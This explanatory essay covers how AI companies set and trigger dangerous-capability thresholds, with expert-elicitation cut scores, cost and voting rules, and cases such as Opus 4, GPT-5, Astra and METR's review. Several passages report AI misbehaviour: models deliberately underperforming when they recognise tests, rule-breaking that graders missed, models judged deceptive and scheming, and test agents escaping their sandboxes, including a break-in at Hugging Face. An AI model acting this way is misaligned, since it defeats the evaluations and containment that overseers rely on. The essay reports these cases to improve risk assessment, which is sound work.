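Neither method described so far estimates how much harm corresponds to a given score. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried to do this in a pilot study for SaferAI, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Each task is listed with the fastest human team's time, a rough measure of its difficulty.

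The researchers chose five tasks, which had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each task, they asked cybersecurity experts to assume it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimate the chance that a criminal group with that model would succeed in creating malware. They told the experts that the chance without a model was 25 percent, a figure from professional forecasters.

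The researchers invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of these couldn't attend, and two more left after the first hour of the two-hour online workshop. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of them for misreading what they were asked. The experts worked in two groups and followed the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes for each task.

They estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. The raw answers behind these ranges showed little agreement. For the three hardest tasks, only five people's answers remain, three from Group A and two from Group B.

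| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task solved | Group A average | Group B average | Average of all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that competition tasks are neat and isolated, while real malware has to work in a messy environment. Discussion had led each group to a shared view, so the five answers provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Lorenz and Fritz appear to have tested their simulated experts against these same two groups.

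Suppose a company wanted safeguards once the chance of success passed 50 percent. Group A would put the cut score at the 244-minute task, while Group B wouldn't put it anywhere on the benchmark. The average of all five answers passes 50 percent only at the 330-minute task, but their median is 55 percent at the 244-minute task. The company could therefore get three different results from the same five people, depending on whom it listened to and how it combined their answers.

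Human solving time was also an imperfect scale. Two Group A experts thought a model that could solve the 123-minute task would help criminals less than one that could solve only the 42-minute task, and one explained that the longer task was more tedious than creative. Some participants said seeing the tasks in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their estimate each time. A random order would have reduced that pressure.

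The pilot is now mainly of historical interest. The models it treated as current could reliably solve most tasks that took the fastest human teams up to about half an hour. Models have since solved nearly all of Cybench, which was the most extreme case the experts considered. The benchmark can no longer distinguish between strong models, and the experts gave no estimate for capabilities beyond it. Anthropic cites other tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1's cyber abilities.

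### From one step to a whole attack

The pilot covered only one step of an attack. In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a fuller method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the range of attackers, targets and methods.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success at each stage and damage per success.
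3. Estimate these without AI.
4. Choose test results that could indicate how much a model changes them.
5. Ask experts how much each quantity changes at a given test result.
6. Combine the estimates by computer simulation.

Suppose ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success does 2 million dollars of damage, for a yearly total of 20 million. Experts think that a model scoring 70 on some benchmark would attract five more groups and raise the success rate to 8 percent. Yearly damage would then be 15 × 20 × 0.08 × 2 million, or 48 million dollars, an increase of 28 million. If the company allows at most 25 million dollars of added damage, its cut score has to be somewhat below 70.

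Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. A score of 70 might correspond to a 55 percent chance of exceeding the limit, and a score of 60 to a 20 percent chance. The company still has to choose what chance it will tolerate.

The big advantage of this method is that someone may notice if a number is wrong. If the risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and insurers see no change, the researchers know to look for the mistake. They couldn't check a claim that an AI model "significantly helps" attackers in the same way.

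Later applications to ransomware had the weaknesses described earlier. Experts expected AI to help most at different steps from the ones where models got stuck, and simulated experts disagreed widely about the number of attackers. A cut score based on any of these estimates would have looked equally precise.

### Borrowing the pass mark from exams

Exam boards have a similar problem when they have to turn a description such as "competent to practise" into a number of correct answers. In the Angoff method, named after the testing specialist William Angoff, judges imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score she would expect the candidate to get, and the average of these scores across judges is the pass mark.

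For AI, the borderline candidate could be a model that is only just able to coach a biology graduate through work that normally requires a specialist. Here are three invented judges and a test of five harmless laboratory questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 45% | 40% | 20% |
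| Expected score out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.25 |

The average is 2.98 out of 5, or about 60 percent. Its standard error is 7.5 percentage points, so three judges are too few to distinguish a cut score of 60 percent from one of 55 or 65.

Judge C is the most cautious because she thinks a model could be dangerous even if it gets more than half of the questions wrong. A lower cut score is more cautious here because it brings safeguards in sooner, whereas in a medical exam a higher pass mark is more cautious because it keeps bad doctors out. Judges with experience of exams may need a reminder of this, and organisers who round the result should round it down.

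In the bookmark method, judges see the questions in order of difficulty and mark the last one that the borderline candidate would have at least a two-in-three chance of answering. A statistical model then converts the mark into a score. In the simplest version, a candidate of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with this probability:

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A candidate has a two-thirds chance of answering a question correctly when their ability, θ, is 0.69 higher than the question's difficulty, b. Suppose five questions have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the judges mark the third. The borderline candidate then has an ability of 0.69 and an expected score of 3.1 out of 5, or 62 percent. If the organisers had asked about a one-in-two chance instead, the judges should have marked a harder question. Leaving the mark on the third would have lowered the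 cut score to 50 percent.

The bookmark method is quicker because judges don't have to give a number for every question. But it suits AI less well because it assumes that anyone who can answer a hard question can probably answer the easier ones, and models often fail at things that people find easy.

Both methods also depend on judges knowing what a borderline candidate is like. Teachers know borderline students from experience, but judges of AI have no known example of a model that is just barely dangerous. They could instead imagine a human, such as a laboratory assistant who is only just able to coach a beginner, and many of them will have worked with someone like that. The cut score would then have the same weakness as any human baseline, but it would at least refer to the person the threshold describes rather than the average expert.

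### Yellow lines

A company with several tests also needs a rule for combining them. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings. Each yellow line describes a concrete scenario that could lead to a red-line outcome, and combines where the model is in use, who or what poses the threat, and the ability that makes the harm possible. Under the framework, developers strengthen safeguards and control the release of a model in the yellow zone, and suspend development or release of one in the red zone.

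The laboratory tested 18 models that were available by July 2025. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the researchers couldn't rule out that most were in the yellow zone, and wrote that they would need to analyze the threats in more detail to decide.

Yellow lines make a company prepare before the danger is severe, and they depend on the setting as well as the score. But some of the biological and chemical tests measure both a model's knowledge and how often it refuses to answer. A model that has the knowledge but refuses may then score like one without it, even though users can often remove the refusals from a downloaded model. Reporting knowledge and refusals separately would be clearer.

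A line based on several tests also needs a rule for how many must be positive before a model counts as crossing it. If three independent tests each give a false alarm 5 percent of the time, a rule requiring only one positive result will give a false alarm about 14 percent of the time. Requiring all three to be positive nearly eliminates false alarms, but a real danger can then be missed because one test is insensitive.

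### Tests that models outgrow, recognise or cheat

A cut score stops being useful once every new model passes it. By November 2025, Opus 4.5 had passed most of the cut scores in one of Anthropic's sets of AI research tasks. On one task, the cut score was a 100-fold speedup of some code, and the model reached 252-fold. On another set of tasks, the cut score was 0.6 and the model scored 0.604. Three months later, Anthropic reported that its automated tests for the higher biological threshold were also largely saturated, so it relied mainly on trials with people and on expert probing.

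New tests haven't kept up with the models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that the latest automated test for the novel-weapons threshold that its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Companies could reduce this problem by writing the next test when models reach about half of the current cut score, instead of waiting until they pass it.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and deliberately do badly. Suppose the cut score is 60 percent and a model would score 75 percent if it tried. If it recognises half of the questions as a test and answers only 40 percent of those correctly, its score drops to 57.5 percent and it appears safe. Shanghai AI Lab checked for this behaviour separately and put several reasoning models in its yellow zone for deception and scheming. A company that finds such behaviour shouldn't use a low score to rule out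 a dangerous capability, because the score may understate the model's ability.

Scores can also be too high. Anthropic stopped trusting two versions of its code-speed task because the software that repeatedly prompted the model to improve its answer often led it to break the rules, and the grader didn't detect this. On some computational biology tasks meant to measure reasoning about new problems, models scored high by finding answers in published work. Someone has to read a sample of the answers before a company can treat a score as evidence that a model has or lacks a capability.

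### Scores that cover only some of the steps

Anthropic's two biological trials test only written plans, so even an accurate score may not account for the practical step that stops an attacker. But a persistent attacker may learn from mistakes that would lose a participant marks.

An average can also hide the most important result, which is how many participants made no critical failures. In the virology trial, the line was an average of 4.5 critical failures out of 18. If each failure were independent and equally likely, a participant at that average would avoid all 18 about 0.6 percent of the time, which supports Anthropic's view that the line is cautious. But the average would also be 4.5 if a quarter of the participants made no critical failures and the rest made six each. That quarter would have written protocols that might work. Companies should therefore publish how many participants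 made no critical failures. Anthropic did report that everyone in the Opus 4 weapon acquisition trial made at least one critical failure.

The experts Anthropic has surveyed generally agree that hands-on skill matters, but some think people overstate it as a barrier. If those experts are right, the cut score on written plans should be lower than if most attackers would fail in the laboratory. Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to estimate how its trial results translate into real-world risk, and has funded longer studies of laboratory skill to improve that estimate.

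## Deciding when divided opinion is enough to act

Even after a company sets its cut scores, it may not know whether a model has crossed a threshold. The model's score may fall between two cut scores, or experts may disagree about what the score means. The company then needs a trigger rule to decide how much doubt is enough to start safeguards.

### Six possible rules

A company could start safeguards when:

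- the evidence proves that the model has crossed the threshold
- nobody can rule out that it has crossed
- a majority of the experts think it has crossed
- any single expert thinks it has crossed
- a high percentile of the experts' combined estimates is above a limit
- waiting has a higher expected cost than acting

These rules can lead to different decisions about the same model. The last rule is the best one to consider first because it shows what the others assume about the consequences of being wrong.

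### Deriving the cost rule

Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. A false alarm occurs if the company starts safeguards and the model hasn't crossed. The resulting loss, C, includes the computing power used, the delay and the legitimate requests blocked. A miss occurs if the company waits and the model has crossed. The resulting loss, M, is the harm that safeguards would have prevented, minus the losses they would have caused.

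Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C

Expected cost of waiting = p × M

Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (C + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability is above 1/20, or 5 percent. In the earlier example of five experts, the mean of 7.7 percent justifies safeguards if a miss is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. The median of 2 percent justifies them only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad.

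The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the costs that a rule implies. The table does this for each rule, treating a company's confidence as the probability it gives to a threshold being crossed.

| Rule | Probability needed to act | Assumption about costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof, with 95% confidence | 95% | A false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss |
| More likely than not | 50% | Both mistakes are equally bad |
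| 90th percentile is above the limit | 10% | A miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Failure to rule out with 95% confidence | 5% | A miss is 19 times as bad |
| Failure to rule out with 99% confidence | 1% | A miss is 99 times as bad |

Waiting for proof might be reasonable before a drastic step such as deleting a model, but it makes little sense before adding a filter that blocks some questions about viruses. A rule-out standard is more cautious, but how cautious depends on how confident the company has to be that a model lacks the capability. If the standard demands complete certainty, every model will trigger safeguards, because nobody can be completely certain.

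The main objection to the cost rule is that nobody knows C or M, but a company may only need a rough ratio. If it believes that a miss is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it should act when the probability is above 10 percent and needn't act when it is below 1 percent, so the exact ratio matters only between those two values.

The threshold for acting also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose a false alarm would cost a company 50 million dollars, and a miss would cost society 950 million, of which the company would pay 50 million. The company should act when the probability passes 5 percent if it counts everyone's losses, but it would wait until 50 percent if it counted only its own. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the ratio of the two costs, or at least for the company to publish it.

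### Using an upper percentile

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues propose a rule based on a computer simulation like the one in the previous section, with expert estimates for each stage of an attack. Safeguards would start if the 90th percentile of the simulated results exceeded a limit fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the attack's chance of success. With that limit, a 10 percent chance that the AI model doubles the attack's chance of success would be enough.

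The rule also requires that most of the help come at the stages where attackers now get stuck. Otherwise a model could trigger it by helping with background knowledge that attackers can already find. No company can apply the rule yet because there are no estimates for those stages.

Using a high percentile lets a worried minority affect the result, but only if the minority is large enough and sure enough. Suppose twelve experts have equal weight, the organisers average their probability distributions, and only the worried experts think the true value could be above the limit. One worried expert has about 8 percent of the weight, so she can't move the 90th percentile above the limit alone. Two worried experts can if both are nearly sure that the true value is above it.

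The same paper treats doubt the opposite way for cyberattacks, requiring safeguards only after a model has demonstrated the ability. This difference is easier to defend if tests of cyber ability are good and tests of biological ability are poor, because a company can require a demonstration only where one is possible.

### Ten experts voting

Votes are simpler than simulations, but the result depends heavily on how many votes are required. Suppose ten experts each vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each has a 10 percent chance of voting yes if it hasn't and a 60 percent chance if it has.

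If the experts judge independently, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The chance that at least one notices a real crossing is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99 percent. For a rule that needs k votes, where q is each expert's chance of voting yes, the chance of triggering safeguards is the sum, from i = k to 10, of:

(number of ways to choose i experts from 10) × qⁱ × (1 − q)¹⁰⁻ⁱ

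The last two columns of the table show the results if the experts' opinions are correlated. In this scenario, all ten experts give the same answer half the time, because they rely on the same evidence, and judge independently the other half. Each expert is as accurate as before, and the correlation between any two experts' answers is 0.5.

| Votes needed | False alarms, independent | Crossings caught, independent | False alarms, correlated | Crossings caught, correlated |
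| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% | 99.99% | 38% | 80% |
| 2 | 26% | 99.8% | 18% | 80% |
| 3 | 7% | 98.8% | 8.5% | 79% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 94.5% | 5.6% | 77% |
| 6 (majority) | 0.01% | 63% | 5% | 62% |

If experts judge independently, requiring a majority before acting almost never causes a false alarm, but it misses more than a third of real threshold crossings. The single-dissenter rule, under which one expert's concern is enough to act, catches nearly all of them but would trigger safeguards for most harmless models.

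Requiring three of the ten experts to say yes does much better than requiring one or a majority. If one model in ten has really crossed the threshold, and a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the average loss per model is 0.09C with three votes, 0.59C with one and 0.70C with a majority, where C is the loss from one false alarm. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The chance of a real crossing rises from 0.6 percent when two experts say yes to 7.6 percent when three do, which is above the 5 percent needed to justify acting.

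Correlation between experts makes both the majority rule and the single-dissenter rule less reliable. The majority's false alarm rate rises more than 300 times, because all the experts can now make the same mistake. The single-dissenter rule misses a fifth of real crossings, because sometimes all ten experts have the same blind spot and nobody dissents. Requiring three votes still gives the lowest average loss in this example, but that loss rises to 0.47C. Recruiting experts with different evidence would help more than adjusting the number of votes required.

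A company that wants fewer alarms can also manipulate the single-dissenter rule by inviting fewer experts. The chance of a false alarm is 88 percent with 20 independent experts but 41 percent with five. It makes more sense for one dissent to trigger an investigation of the dissenter's evidence, followed by a new vote.

Like the count in Anthropic's staff survey, a vote also doesn't show how confident people are. If ten experts each think there is a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold, they will all vote no, and even the single-dissenter rule won't start safeguards, although 30 percent is six times the 5 percent line. It's therefore better to ask experts for probabilities and apply the cost rule to the combined figure.

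### Safeguards without proof: Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a threshold. According to Anthropic, the policy also required them until the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted weaker protections.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reasons for the decision. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on weapons-related tasks, and some outside specialists who probed the model found its performance "qualitatively different" from anything they had tested before. These results didn't prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because a model can differ greatly from earlier ones and still be below it. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model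 released at the same time, didn't come close to the threshold, so the company wasn't simply applying the stronger protections to every new model.

Anthropic had also prepared by deciding, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, to apply the stronger protections to its next most capable model even if it couldn't yet show that they were necessary. By the time experts tested Opus 4, much of the work on the safeguards was done. The safeguards still required extra computation and blocked some legitimate requests, but a false alarm would have done far more harm if Anthropic had needed to delay the release for months to build them.

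OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 in August 2025. It treated the reasoning version of the model as High and switched on the associated safeguards, as it had with ChatGPT agent, although it didn't have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both decisions fit a rule-out standard, and the companies would have decided the opposite if they had waited for proof. Neither company published how many experts thought its model had crossed the threshold, so we can't tell what a majority vote would have decided. They also didn't publish a probability, so readers can't tell whether they acted on a 5 percent or a 50 percent chance.

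We also can't say whether either decision was a false alarm. If nobody misuses a protected model, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may not have been dangerous. A company that wants to learn from such decisions has to keep testing the model's underlying ability after adding safeguards.

### Astra: from doubt to confirmation in 25 days

OpenAI's Astra is a rare case in which a company acted on doubt and then reached a firm conclusion. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

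On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on a few days of testing and experts' assessments, it couldn't rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Work on Astra could continue wherever the new controls were in place. By 18 August, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. A partial pause like this costs less than a complete one, so under the cost rule, a company can justify it at a lower probability.

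On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on this test than the company's previous model. In sessions led by experts, it also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

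If OpenAI had waited for proof, the stricter controls would have started about three and a half weeks later, while the company was still developing a model that turned out to be Critical. Acting without proof was clearly right here. But one success doesn't show how often the rule gives false alarms, and companies may be more likely to publish cases in which they were right.

The trigger may still have come too late, since even a very cautious rule has no effect until someone collects the evidence. Critical safeguards have to apply during development, and OpenAI must have trained Astra to a high level before it could run the tests. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in the previous three weeks, when the company had deliberately lowered their safeguards. Astra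 wasn't involved in the most serious escape, the break-in at Hugging Face, but the escapes were a reason to test it sooner.

OpenAI also uses a much faster rule for alerts during training. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A threshold panel could use a similar rule-out standard with a deadline of days or weeks.

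### Anthropic's decision about the speed of AI research

In November 2026, Anthropic acted on a forecast. Its threshold for AI research covers both expected and observed doublings in the rate of progress. In an early version of its prospectus for investors, the company warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic concluded in an amendment of 10 November that it met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

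A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on a forecast has a big advantage for this kind of threshold. If Anthropic waited until it had observed a full year of doubled progress, it would already have gained an extra year's worth of progress before it acted. Anterola and colleagues propose a backward-looking rule for AI research, which requires a company's models to have improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend over at least three months. Using Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks, they calculate that progress up to Claude Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the earlier rate,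 which is more than double but well short of five times.

Outsiders can't easily check a company's forecast. The company could make it too early because it wants to look responsible, or too late because it wants to avoid extra work. Publishing a probability and a date would help, such as a 70 percent chance that progress will have doubled by June. People could then compare the forecast with what happened and learn how far to trust the next one.

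### METR's criticism of the August report

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's progress, for which METR had access to private data and about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

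These ranges include the threshold of 2, so METR's evidence couldn't prove a crossing or rule one out. Under a rule-out standard, that uncertainty would have been enough reason to act.

Anthropic had given a firmer answer in its August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version acknowledged that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

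In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July. But METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two organisations therefore disagreed less about the danger than about how to report an estimate so close to the threshold.

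Suppose Anthropic had privately seen a 40 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. Its best guess would have been "not yet", which would also have been the right answer under a more-likely-than-not rule. Under the cost rule, it should have acted if a miss was more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That condition seems very easy to meet, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is certain. Anthropic published only its best guess, so readers couldn't see how close the decision was.

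In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate all of it.

Outsiders can only partly judge who was right. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. A published probability would still have depended heavily on judgment, but it would at least have shown how uncertain the researchers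 were.

### Can precaution make a threshold uninformative?

If a company treats every strong model as if it had crossed a threshold, people can no longer learn much about a model from the label. This has partly happened at OpenAI, which was still "treating" new versions of GPT-5.6 as High in biology and cyberattack a year after GPT-5. Readers can't tell from this wording whether the company had become nearly certain or still had the same doubts.

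Anthropic's wording for Opus 4 caused similar confusion. A reader of the online post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached a level differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The safeguards may be the same in both cases, but the difference matters a lot to anyone trying to learn how dangerous models are.

In the voting example, an alarm under the single-dissenter rule is weak evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. If one model in ten has crossed it and the experts judge independently, only 15 percent of alarms under that rule are real, compared with 61 percent when three votes are required and 99.8 percent when a majority is required. People who hear mostly false alarms may start to ignore them. The company also has less reason to pay for better tests once the safeguards are on, because a clearer result might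 not change anything.

But this is mainly a problem with how companies report their decisions. A company can start safeguards when it thinks the chance of a crossing is 5 percent, and publish that estimate. It can also keep "safeguards required" separate from "threshold crossed", as OpenAI did with Astra when it announced its doubt and its conclusion on different dates. Once a company has switched on the safeguards for one level, it is more useful to ask whether the model has reached the next. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI presented its tests of GPT-5.5 as a way of ruling out Critical, since it was already treating the model as High.

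### Rewording a threshold as models approach it

A trigger rule does little if the company can change the threshold whenever a model gets close to it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows why people worry about this. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, it published a new policy with a much higher threshold.

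On 2 April, five days before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that the new threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. Some readers had thought it might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said the clarification didn't significantly affect the policy's substance. But doubling productivity is probably easier, because twice as much work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. In the February staff survey, the median employee estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already doubled their productivity. Such self-reports are unreliable, but under the productivity reading they would have been evidence that the company had reached the threshold.

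Companies can also change what happens after a model crosses a threshold. In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The February 2026 rewrite also dropped the company's promise to pause, which Semafor describes as a "binary trigger". One executive said it made little sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

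Critics saw this as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewrite, reports that some observers no longer thought any AI company's safety commitments were worth much. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep.

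GovAI's argument is a good reason to allow revisions, since a threshold written in 2023 may describe the wrong danger. But the objection about timing remains. A company that sees its model approaching a threshold knows the most about whether the wording is wrong, but it also has the strongest motive to think so. The law can add to this motive. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework but not for missing a shared minimum, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

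The record since then is mixed. Anthropic eventually announced that it had met the reworded threshold, so the new wording didn't let it avoid the question forever. Eleven days after it first raised concerns about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework, but on 1 September it still judged the model by the existing wording. A general rule could require any company that changes a threshold to apply the old wording to every model already in training, and to publish the result under both versions. The company could then correct a bad threshold without leaving people to wonder whether the change was meant to help a particular model.

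### When a company can reverse a trigger

A false alarm costs less if the company can quickly reverse its decision. Suppose safeguards cost 10 million dollars a month and missing a dangerous capability would cost 1 billion. If a false alarm would last a year, it would cost 120 million dollars, and the company should act if the probability that the model has the capability is above about 11 percent. If new tests could correct the mistake within a month, the false alarm would cost 10 million dollars, and the company should act above about 1 percent.

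When Anthropic released Opus 4, it reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold, and it continued to test the model. Anterola and colleagues list the threshold as still crossed for later models up to Mythos Preview, so the precaution lasted in practice.

OpenAI resumed Astra's development for a different reason. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and confirmed four days later that Astra was Critical. Both the controls and the evidence of danger had become stronger. A company should say in advance whether a pause will end when the model proves less capable than experts feared, when the safeguards are good enough, or in either case. If a pause ends only because the safeguards have improved, those safeguards have to stay in place.

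A company needs new evidence to remove safeguards on the grounds that a model is less dangerous than experts thought. It could, for example, start safeguards when the experts' mean probability that the model is above the threshold reaches 5 percent, and remove them only when it falls to 2 percent, so that small changes in opinion don't keep switching them on and off. Moving the five-expert panel's mean from 7.7 to 2 percent would take evidence that is about four times as likely if the model is below the threshold as if it is above.

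The company also has to account for every test it runs. If each test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, a company that runs five independent tests on such a model has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one favourable result. It should choose the test beforehand and publish all the results. The experts who raised the alarm can help by writing down, before testing begins, what result would change their minds.

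A threshold based on a forecast also needs a date. If Anthropic's expected doubling hasn't appeared by then, the company could withdraw its finding, provided outside evaluators who have seen the private data agree that progress has slowed. Otherwise the finding should stand and the company should set a new date. Safeguards shouldn't end automatically when a date passes, because a company could then remove them by not running the tests.
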